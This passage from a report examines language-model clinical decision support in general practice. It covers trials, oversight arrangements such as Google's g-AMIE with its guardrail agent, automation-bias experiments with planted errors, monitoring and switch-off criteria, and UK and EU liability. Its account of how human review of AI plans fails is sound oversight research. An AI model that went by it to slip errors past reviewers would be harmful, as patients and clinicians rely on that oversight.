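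The same rule applies to the Kenyan trial. The reviewers attributed no serious event to AI Consult among 4,693 patients, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, assuming they would have recognised such an event. This kind of limit holds only for similar patients under similar conditions, so it doesn't cover pregnant patients in Boston, or chats where no supervisor explains afterwards when to seek emergency care.

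### Months of care and several decisions

A limited search of PubMed and arXiv found no trial that followed patients for months across several decisions supported by a language-model system. The Stanford trial of insulin dosing involved repeated decisions, but only about one drug.

Other randomised trials have tested help with a single visit. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared patients who talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist with patients who didn't, among 2,069 in total. Consultations were 29% shorter when patients used the chatbot alone, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. The main results don't include patients' health. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a structured assistant with an ordinary chatbot for one upcoming appointment.

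There is less evidence on long-term conditions. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, includes only five studies of clinical decision support. In *Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management*, people newly diagnosed with high blood pressure had it under better control after a month if their doctor's prescription matched what ChatGPT later suggested. The doctors had not seen the suggestions, and confounding could explain the difference.

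A longer trial would need a different design from the Kenyan one. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 patients for seeing officers from both groups. Ruth deals with two GPs and a pharmacist within nine weeks, so a year-long trial that randomised individual clinicians would have to exclude most patients like her. Randomising whole practices would avoid this, but the trial would have to be larger. The researchers could record whether each planned test took place and who acted on the result, as well as blood pressure and hospital admissions.

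## How clinicians check the recommendations

In Boston, a physician watched each of AMIE's chats as it happened. In Nairobi, clinical officers saw a red warning only when the software found a serious problem in their notes. Utah plans for doctors to check a small sample of renewals each month. These are all forms of human oversight, but they give clinicians very different chances to prevent harm.

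### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can still stop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | A wrong reply, before or soon after the patient reads it | Often as long as the conversation |
| Approval before release | A finished note and plan, ideally with the transcript | Anything in the plan | Several minutes for every patient |
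| Alerts only | A warning, when the software sees a problem | The step that triggered the warning | Little per patient |
| Audit afterwards | A sample of completed cases | Later steps for that patient, and the same mistake in other patients | Minutes per sampled case |

Live supervision stops mistakes soonest, but it limits a service to as many patients as its doctors can follow. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat assistant on the telehealth platform Alan. A GP must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the chat. Afterwards, the GP reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient.

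Responding to alerts takes clinicians much less time than reviewing every recommendation. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer. But when there is no alert, clinicians can't tell whether the advice is sound or the software has missed a problem.

An audit is likely to find common mistakes but miss rare ones. If 2 of 1,000 renewals are dangerous and doctors later check a random 5% of all 1,000, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the dangerous ones.

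In approval before release, also called asynchronous oversight, a clinician reviews the case after the patient has consulted the AI and before the patient gets any advice. The clinician can do this at any convenient time, but the patient has to wait.

### How g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice

Google built a version of AMIE for this arrangement, called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It interviews patients by text but must not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. It could ask Ruth when her ankles began to swell and whether she gets breathless lying down, but it could not tell her that amlodipine was the likely cause of the swelling.

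g-AMIE interviews the patient in three phases. It first takes a history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient said, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

Patients often press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A second program, the guardrail agent, checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, trying up to three times. When an actor playing a patient asked about cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities. Taken literally, the rule against giving advice would also stop g-AMIE from telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, so a clinic would need an exception for emergencies.

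After the chat, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a format most doctors know. SOAP stands for Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and Plan. g-AMIE also drafts a message to the patient.

The overseeing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message on one screen and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. All ten physicians who helped design the screen wanted the transcript to be easy to reach. If Ruth mentioned breathlessness and the note left it out, the physician could find it only in the transcript. The physician might not learn about the breathlessness at all if g-AMIE never asked about it.

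### Sixty simulated patients

Google tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios. Actors played out each one three times by text: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. The clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and 19 independent physicians rated the results.

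| Share of scenarios, except in the second row | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Average share of listed warning signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| First diagnosis correct, as scored by a language model | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overseer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
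| Raters agreed with the overseer's decision | 50% | 28% | 40% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most for safety. Overseers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios, but the raters agreed with their decision in only 30. In 26 scenarios, the raters thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other four they thought there was too little information. Some of these cases are probably differences of opinion between doctors, but the overseers still sent many messages that the raters considered flawed.

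The edits also made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios and better in four. Its diagnoses were already good, so a change was more likely to lower the rating than raise it, while edits to the human clinicians' notes generally improved the diagnoses. In g-AMIE's plans, edits tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the follow-up. The improvement in follow-up is useful for long-term care, because the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better than g-AMIE at choosing appropriate follow-up.

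Overseers were better at removing invented details. These appeared at a rate of 12.5% in g-AMIE's notes, while misremembered details appeared at a rate of 21% in the physicians' notes and 14.3% in those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find a mistake like this by comparing the note with the transcript. Omissions from a plan are harder to notice. For example, one published note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

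Reviewing a case took around 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. The comparison is rough because the two studies involved different doctors and scenarios. Reviews of g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, seven overseers described editing as mentally demanding. Besides sending the message or asking for a follow-up, they wanted other options, such as phoning the patient or ordering a test.

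Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a fair comparison of AI and clinicians. Physicians normally think about the diagnosis as they ask questions and tell the patient what they think, but in this study they were asked to hold back while communicating by text, with no training in the method. The comparison of g-AMIE's plans before and after physicians edited them is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how well the clinicians adapted. It showed no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. The study therefore shows that approval before release is workable, but not that it makes the plans safer.

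### When doctors receive wrong advice

Google did not plant errors in g-AMIE's notes, so its study can't show how often a reviewer would accept a dangerous plan. Other researchers have given doctors wrong advice on purpose to measure automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using and questioning language models. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

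Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of their six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group's scores fell only on the three cases with flawed advice, they fell by about 28 points on those cases.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases and the other group had it on only three, so part of the gap may come from losing the benefit of good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

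*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of wrong advice from doctors' own mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The software produced suggestions every time but showed them only in consultations chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. Much of the agreement with wrong advice was therefore a mistake that doctors would have made anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

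In the same study, doctors with the assistant included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors without it. They also took 10.7% longer. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so it may have appeared more useful than it would be in a clinic. One of the affiliations listed on the paper is the company that makes the assistant.

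An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A GP who has approved 200 sound plans may be in a similar position when reviewing a bad one.

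### Training, explanations and warning lights

Experience seems to reduce automation bias, as it did for the radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, also found that more radiology training strongly protected against it, but only 20 residents took part. The evidence that training in AI helps is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of it and still scored lower when the advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, so untrained doctors might have done even worse.

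*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also reports that people defer to software more when its advice is harder to verify. A citation to a 40-page guideline may therefore protect less against errors than a link to the relevant paragraph.

There is better evidence for warnings about the specific case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the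 other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which part of the display helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A green light beside such a mistake could make a doctor less likely to question it.

### Whether human review is a weak safeguard

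A reviewer can correct a wrong recommendation or spoil a right one. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and *d* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. After review, the share that is wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*.

If 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewing clinician corrects half of those but wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones, review reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If better software cuts its error rate to 2% and the clinician's rates stay the same, review raises the error rate from 2% to about 3%.

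*Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025), written for a medical defence organisation, raises the concern that as the software improves, the clinician meant to catch its errors may introduce more of them. Clinicians get tired, rush and anchor on first impressions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ, 2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who use the same AI.

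Research on human–AI teams gives this argument some support. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

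The main argument for having clinicians check the recommendations is that clinicians and software make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because each could often make up for the other's failures. The people and the models in that study worked from the same written cases, but a clinician in a practice may know much more than the software. In *GPs are adopting AI faster than we understand it*, Chireka describes a patient whose AI summary was tidy and complete, but he could tell from the patient's manner that the visit was not routine.

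The formula also counts all errors equally. A needless edit to Ruth's review date matters far less than a missed case of heart failure, so a reviewer who makes several small mistakes but catches one dangerous plan may still be worth having. Rattan himself considers clinicians essential for now, because AI systems remain fragile and can't fully understand what a patient values.

Some evidence also suggests that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy AI output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by specialists who had received the chatbot's report from notes by those who hadn't. The doctors may have thought for themselves, or the report may have had little effect on their decisions, in which case we can learn little from the trial about how they would treat a wrong report.

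A review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the software didn't have, as when a pharmacist calls Ruth and asks how many pillows she sleeps on. But a GP who reads 40 AI-written notes at the end of the day is close to the situation Rattan fears.

### What the reviewer of a sequence needs

g-AMIE's screen shows one consultation. That is enough to judge whether a plan fits the conversation, but at a later visit an error may already be in the record the plan started from. The reviewer then needs five more pieces of information.

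| Information | What the screen might show for Ruth in week 9 |
|---|---|
| Earlier AI judgements, marked as such | "Possible heart failure": software suggestion from week 7, not confirmed by a clinician |
| What has changed since the last review | New kidney result; a fortnight of home readings; amlodipine started nine weeks ago |
| A fresh assessment made without the earlier conclusion | "Side effect of amlodipine more likely than heart failure" |
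| Overdue tests | Blood test for heart failure, requested in week 7, no result |
| A named person for follow-up | The practice pharmacist, by name, to call on Friday |

The label in the first row should stay with the statement in every later summary and referral letter until a clinician confirms or removes it, so that a guess isn't mistaken for a diagnosis. The list of changes helps because people are bad at comparing two long notes line by line.

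To limit anchoring, the screen can show where the fresh assessment differs from the earlier conclusion. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a similar comparison, in which 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed cases separately and the system then showed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians with the usual resources and 90% for the AI alone. Whether the AI or the clinician gave the first opinion made no significant difference.

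Clinicians don't have time to assess the patient afresh at every contact, but a practice could require it when a new symptom appears, a treatment has failed, or a result doesn't fit the working diagnosis. Ruth's swollen ankles in week 6 would count as a new symptom.

The last two rows cover things that haven't happened, which are easy to miss in a list of past events. The last row needs more than "GP to review", because three GPs can each assume another will do it.

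### Which steps need approval first

Approval before release is most useful for a step that is hard to undo, could do harm before the next contact, and would probably go unnoticed afterwards. These features depend on one another because a clinician can easily reverse a wrong dose, for example, but only after somebody notices the error.

| Step in Ruth's care | Can a clinician undo it? | How soon could a mistake do harm? | Would anybody notice? | Suggested check |
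|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the overdue kidney test | Yes | Very unlikely to do harm | Yes | Audit |
| Ask for a fortnight of home readings | Yes | Slowly | Yes, when the readings arrive | Audit |
| Tell her to get emergency help if she is breathless at rest | Yes | Delay is the main danger | Yes | Release at once, then audit |
| Stop amlodipine | Yes | Over weeks, as blood pressure rises | If she keeps measuring | Approval |
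| Raise ramipril | Usually | Within days or weeks | Only with a blood test | Approval, with a recent kidney result |
| Start furosemide | The drug, but not a fall | Within days | Perhaps not, as side effects can look like a new illness | Approval |
| Record heart failure as a diagnosis | In principle | Slowly, through later decisions | Unlikely | Approval |
| Close her online request without an appointment | If she comes back | Within days, if the cause is serious | Only if she knows what to watch for | Approval |

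The last two rows are easy to overlook because neither involves a drug. A diagnosis in the record affects every later plan, and closing a request may remove the next chance to find a mistake. In contrast, software that changes an insulin dose by two units can reasonably act without approval if it has a firm maximum and gets a new reading every morning.

Rules written in advance and applied by an ordinary program should determine which steps a clinician must check. If the language model made that choice, an error in its reasoning could lead to a bad recommendation and also prevent a clinician from checking it. Dinc and Ardic take a similar position in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* and would require explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions.

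### A day of reviewing

Suppose an AI system prepares 40 plans a day for a practice where a consultation takes ten minutes. If reviewing a plan takes 60% as long as a consultation, as in Google's study, each review takes six minutes. If the reviewer also asks to see 7% of the patients, as Google's overseers did, that adds about three consultations a day.

40 × 6 + 3 × 10 = 270 minutes

That is four and a half hours, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for 40 ordinary consultations.

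Now suppose that only 12 of the plans contain a step that needs approval, and that the practice audits three of the other 28. Fifteen reviews take 90 minutes, and one extra consultation brings the total to 100 minutes. This saves time, but nobody reads the remaining 25 plans.

The time saved depends heavily on the figure of six minutes per review. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each written case. At that pace, 40 reviews and three consultations would take about six and a quarter hours, and the practice would save almost no time. A GP who spent two minutes on each plan would finish all 40 in 80 minutes, but would have little time to read the transcripts.

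### Testing, updates and switching off

A GP who checks one plan at a time may not notice that the software has begun to make the same mistake with many patients. Dinc and Ardic describe monitoring at three levels: missing or inconsistent data in a single encounter, patterns such as how often clinicians override the software, and changes in performance over time or between groups of patients. The checks and figures below are suggestions for practices, not official standards.

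**Local testing.** Before any patient receives the software's advice, the practice could run the software in the background for a few weeks and compare its plans with what the GPs did. The test should include patients with several long-term conditions and patients who are not native English speakers, a group that Chireka tells GPs to ask suppliers about. It should also include old cases in which the first diagnosis turned out to be wrong, to see how quickly the software changes its plan. If the software misses no emergency in 200 requests, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be up to 1.5% by the rule of three, so staff should add known emergencies to the test.

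A useful incident report records the software version, the patient state it used, its recommendation and any change the reviewer made. Staff should report errors they caught as well as those that reached patients, and trace each one back to the first step that went wrong. If Ruth falls in month 4, a report that begins with the fall will leave out the question that nobody asked in week 6. A practice can also add invented patients with deliberately wrong plans to the review queue. The share of these plans that reviewers catch is an estimate of *c*.

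Suppliers sometimes replace the underlying model, and the new one can make new mistakes even if its average score is better. The practice could keep 100 test cases, run them before and after each update, and have a clinician read every plan that has changed in substance. Each case should be run several times, because a language model's answers vary even without an update. For the first fortnight after an update, every plan could also require a reviewer's approval.

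**Switching off.** The practice should agree on its criteria before it starts, when nobody has yet come to depend on the software. It might stop the system if any of these happens:

- the software contributes to serious harm or misses an emergency
- the same dangerous error appears in two patients
- the supplier changes the model without notice
- plans wait longer for approval than the patients can safely wait
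- clinicians override far more plans than usual

The limit on overrides needs to be a specific number. If clinicians normally override 10% of plans, they will override 20 or more in a batch of 100 by chance only about once in 500 batches, so 20 would be a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate. A sudden fall in overrides also needs attention, because it may mean that clinicians have stopped reading the plans.

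One named person should be able to switch the system off the same day, without a meeting. When that happens, many patients will be partway through a plan, with tests still to come and reviews scheduled only in the software. The practice therefore needs an up-to-date list, stored outside the system, of every open plan, its next step and the person responsible. Without that list, staff could miss Ruth's blood test once the software tracking it is switched off.

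## Who is accountable when a patient is harmed

Suppose that in week 7 a GP accepts a program's suggestion that Ruth's swelling is due to heart failure, and prescribes furosemide. The swelling was a side effect of amlodipine, and in month 4 Ruth becomes dizzy, falls and breaks her hip. She may want an explanation, compensation, or some assurance that the practice won't repeat the mistake. "Accountability" can mean any of these, but different parties owe them to her under different rules.

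| Kind of accountability | Who has it | Who enforces it | What Ruth might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional duty | Each clinician | A licensing body, such as the GMC | An investigation of the GP's fitness to practise |
| Legal liability | Anyone whose carelessness or defective product caused the injury | A civil court | Compensation |
| Duty to deploy safely | The practice and whoever chose the software | Health regulators and NHS bodies | A check on how the practice tested the software and trained its staff |
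| Duty to explain | The clinician and the practice | Professional and health regulators | An honest account, including the software's part in the error |

A GP may owe Ruth an explanation without having been negligent, and a software company may have to pay her compensation even though no licensing body has power over it.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, Ruth would have to show that the GP owed her a duty of care, that the care fell below an acceptable standard, and that this caused her injury. English courts judge the standard by the Bolam test. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that a doctor passes the test if a responsible group of fellow doctors would have done the same. The test is hard to apply to new software because doctors haven't yet settled when to follow the software. If most GPs come to rely on a program, ignoring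 it could become evidence of negligence.

In a product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers Great Britain, the injured person has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the injury. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the Act is of little use to someone like Ruth. Software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product. Courts judge a product as it was when the company supplied it, so they may disregard a later update that made it dangerous. Producers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Ruth could sue the developer for negligence instead, but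 she would need evidence of carelessness inside the company.

A wrong recommendation isn't necessarily a defect. Suppose a dosing program recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases, and GPs do so once in 500. A court might find no defect because nobody is entitled to expect perfection, or it might find one because the program made a mistake that no competent doctor would make.

### The case for holding the clinician responsible

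The usual position is that the clinician who makes the final decision is accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues report that NHS England guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. This rule makes sense because the clinician has met the patient, has the training to judge the advice and is free to reject it. It also lets patients know whom to ask and gives clinicians a reason to read a plan carefully.

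The rule also suits people who sue because, as Lawton and colleagues point out, a claim against the doctor needs less evidence than one against a developer. If the doctor is an employee, the employer is usually liable too (vicarious liability) and has to pay, so the patient can expect to receive the money. In England, a state scheme covers negligence claims against NHS GPs. A GP who loses therefore rarely pays personally, but the claimant must still show that the GP was at fault.

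Holding the clinician accountable assumes that they could have known the advice was wrong and could have acted otherwise. Lawton and colleagues doubt this. They warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for systems they don't control, drawing liability away from the system as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, declares an interest as "a potential liability sink". In the paper's example, a program recommends insulin, and the doctor has no way of knowing that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The paper also cites Tesla collisions in which Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

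The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical case from general practice. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests. She tells the practice about recent diarrhoea and vomiting. A dosing support program wrongly recommends an increase, the GP agrees, and a week later the woman needs surgery and intensive care for a bleed. The society, which defends doctors against claims, argues that the developer should share the liability.

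The case is less favourable to the GP than the society suggests. Diarrhoea and vomiting can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the society mentions only blood tests as the program's input. If the program never received the history, the GP had information that should have made her question its advice. She would have a better defence if the patient had been well and the program had miscalculated.

GPs reasonably act on laboratory results every day without being able to inspect the analyser, so a doctor's inability to see inside the software doesn't settle who is accountable either. If the laboratory reports a wrong potassium level and nothing about the patient makes it implausible, the GP has probably not been negligent, and the patient can claim against the laboratory. A patient harmed by a software error may have no similar claim against the developer in Great Britain. The complaint about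 liability sinks is therefore stronger when it rests on the difficulty of making developers pay than when it rests on doctors not knowing how a model works.

A GP's freedom to reject the advice also depends on her practice. If she has two minutes for each plan, she can reject it in theory but has little chance to find out whether she should. Even doctors with more time often miss planted errors.

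### Ways to share the liability

A practice can itself be negligent, for example if it installs a program without training anyone to use it. This liability suits sequences of decisions well, because the practice is often the only party involved in every contact with the patient. It also places responsibility on the people who decide how much time reviewers get and whether anyone tracks overdue tests.

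The Medical Protection Society wants the UK to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability. It argues that developers would design and test more carefully if they had to pay for defects, as manufacturers of drugs and aircraft do. The society helps pay for doctors' defence, so it has an interest in this outcome, but that doesn't affect whether its argument about incentives is sound. The main difficulty is that a developer controls the model but not the practice's data. If a practice supplies a kidney result without its date, a court would have to decide whether the software should have prompted for one.

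Doctors who lose a negligence claim can already ask the developer to contribute to the damages under a 1978 Act. Lawton and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the doctor must first show that the developer is also liable, and the software contract may exclude such claims. They discuss Smith and Fotheringham's proposal for an insurance pool covering clinicians and developers. Ruth could receive compensation from the pool without proving whose error mattered most. Flat premiums would weaken everyone's incentive to be careful, so premiums would need to reflect each party's risk. Fotheringham and Smith later argued in *Accidental injustice* (2024) for planning legal responsibility before healthcare adopts the technology.

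Software design can also change who is responsible. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a program could predict the results of several options instead of recommending one. Ruth's GP might see how likely the swelling is to clear if Ruth stops amlodipine, and how likely if she takes furosemide, then decide with her. The GP would understand the decision she was making. However, a wrong prediction could mislead the GP as badly as a wrong recommendation, and this design does not help with steps that software carries out alone.

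Zhang, Mohindroo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, describe an "accountability vacuum" and ask who would be accountable if a triage tool classed a heart attack as non-urgent. They want clinicians, institutions and developers to share responsibility. When a doctor accepts a tool's advice, current law gives the patient someone to sue, so "vacuum" is too strong. The term is more accurate when a patient follows a program's advice and no clinician sees the case.

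### Why a sequence makes causation harder to prove

Even if several people made mistakes, Ruth has to show that those mistakes caused her fall. English courts usually ask whether the injury would probably have been avoided without the mistake, and "probably" means a chance of more than 50%.

Suppose four parties each missed a step: the first GP, the online form, the second GP and the pharmacist. Each step, taken alone, would have had a 30% chance of preventing the fall. Ruth would lose against each of them separately. Yet if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the four steps would have prevented the fall is

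1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

If one practice were responsible for all four steps, Ruth could argue that its care as a whole probably caused her injury. That would be harder to argue if the form belonged to a software company and the pharmacist worked for someone else.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords applied the 50% rule to a GP's mistake. The GP had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. When several causes combined to produce an injury, courts sometimes accept that one of them made a "material contribution", but it's uncertain how far this would help with a chain of missed opportunities.

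A later clinician's decision also complicates a claim against anyone earlier in the sequence. The software company can argue that the GP made her own judgement, and the GP can argue that the pharmacist should have noticed the error. Lawton and colleagues call the doctor at the end of the chain a "softer target" because causation is easier to prove against that doctor. In a long sequence, the last person could be the one who contributed least. The pharmacist in week 9 may only have continued a drug that someone else started for a diagnosis already in the record.

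The software may change between contacts. If the supplier replaced the model in week 5, a fault in the version that Ruth's practice used in week 0 proves little about the advice in week 7. An expert who runs the current model on Ruth's old notes may get a different answer from the one the practice received.

Omissions leave the least evidence. A log of the online form in week 6 would record Ruth's answers, but not that the form failed to ask about new drugs. She would need to show that a guideline or specification required the question, and that her answer would have changed what the staff did.

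### Three versions of Ruth's case

When the GP accepted the software's advice in week 7, she could have known that it might be wrong, because the record showed when Ruth had started amlodipine. She could also have lowered the dose instead of adding a drug. The negligence claim against her is therefore plausible, and the software's mistake is only a partial excuse. She would be less to blame if the software had summarised the record for her and left out amlodipine. The pharmacist has a better excuse, because the week 9 note listed heart failure as an established diagnosis.

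**Dose changes within limits.** Suppose the insulin software that Ruth uses some years later raises her dose and her blood sugar falls dangerously overnight. Nobody approved that change, so responsibility depends on who made the error possible. A clinician who set a high maximum without checking Ruth's kidneys may be responsible. If the limits were sensible but the software recorded a spoken reading incorrectly, the manufacturer bears more of the responsibility. If the software sent an alert and nobody at the clinic read it for two days, the clinic's arrangements failed. Locking the software can also resemble Autopilot's late handover if it returns the problem to a clinic that has closed for the night.

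**Renewal without review.** Suppose a program renews Ruth's amlodipine for 90 days, and her swelling gets worse because nobody asked about her ankles. No clinician saw the request, so none could have known about the swelling or acted differently. The company is the natural party to hold responsible because it chose the questions and the conditions for passing a case to a doctor. Its best defence may be that many doctors would also have renewed the tablets without asking, so a low standard in ordinary practice could protect it.

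A court or investigator would need different records in each case.

| Version | Records needed to reconstruct it |
|---|---|
| Advice the GP accepts | The patient state the model received, with dates; the exact advice on the screen; the model and guideline versions; the GP's edits; how long she had the plan open |
| Dose changes within limits | The clinician's settings and every change to them; each reading as Ruth gave it and as the software stored it; her reported injections; each calculation; when the clinic received and opened alerts |
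| Renewal without review | Every question and answer; the pharmacy record the program checked; the rule that allowed the renewal; missing test results; any later audit |

Insulin doses set by a fixed rule are the easiest decisions to reconstruct, because an expert can enter the same readings and should get the same dose. A language model may not produce the same output again, so the practice has to keep the original. The practice also needs to keep these records for years, because an adult in England generally has three years to sue after learning of an injury, and the harm may appear long after the decision. Keeping them that long creates a privacy risk, because the logs contain private conversations about patients' health.

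### The rules in the UK

The GMC's *Good medical practice* requires doctors to work within their competence, keep clear records and be open with patients when something goes wrong. A doctor who uses AI still has these duties. Healthcare providers in England, including GP practices, also have a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient, apologise and explain what they know.

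Two NHS standards cover the safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each requires a log of possible hazards, a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, and a clinician responsible for the safety work. A useful hazard log for Ruth's practice would include "software treats an old kidney result as current". An organisation that listed this hazard but did nothing about it would find that hard to defend.

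The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which can cover software intended to diagnose disease or guide treatment. Approval allows a company to sell a device but does not determine who compensates a harmed patient. According to the Medical Protection Society, the MHRA is reviewing its rules for healthcare AI and has asked for views on how manufacturers, organisations and clinicians should share liability.

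Even tools that give no clinical advice can lead to a claim. According to NHS England guidance reported by Pulse, practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI transcription. In June 2026, the health department told Pulse that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on AI and liability.

Reform of the 1987 Act has started but may take years. The terms of reference in the Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission, which advises on law reform, has since published a consultation paper, whose proposals are summarised in its *Product liability*. They would update manufacturers' defences for digital products and extend the final time limit for claims to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. They would also restart that limit when a producer substantially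 modifies a product, which would matter for software whose supplier keeps replacing the model. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new safety rules for products, but it doesn't allocate liability when AI harms someone.

### The rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers and users of "high-risk" AI. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A clinic that gave an untrained doctor 40 plans to approve at the end of the day would be unlikely to meet that duty.

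These duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, which generally include higher-risk medical devices. The Act will also require automatic logs, but these must generally be kept for at least six months. Logs kept only for that minimum would cover Ruth's fall in month 4 but not a stroke several years later.

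Compensation comes under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Medical Protection Society describes its main changes:

- Software counts as a product, including AI sold without hardware.
- Companies can be liable for unsafe updates and for changes in systems that keep learning.
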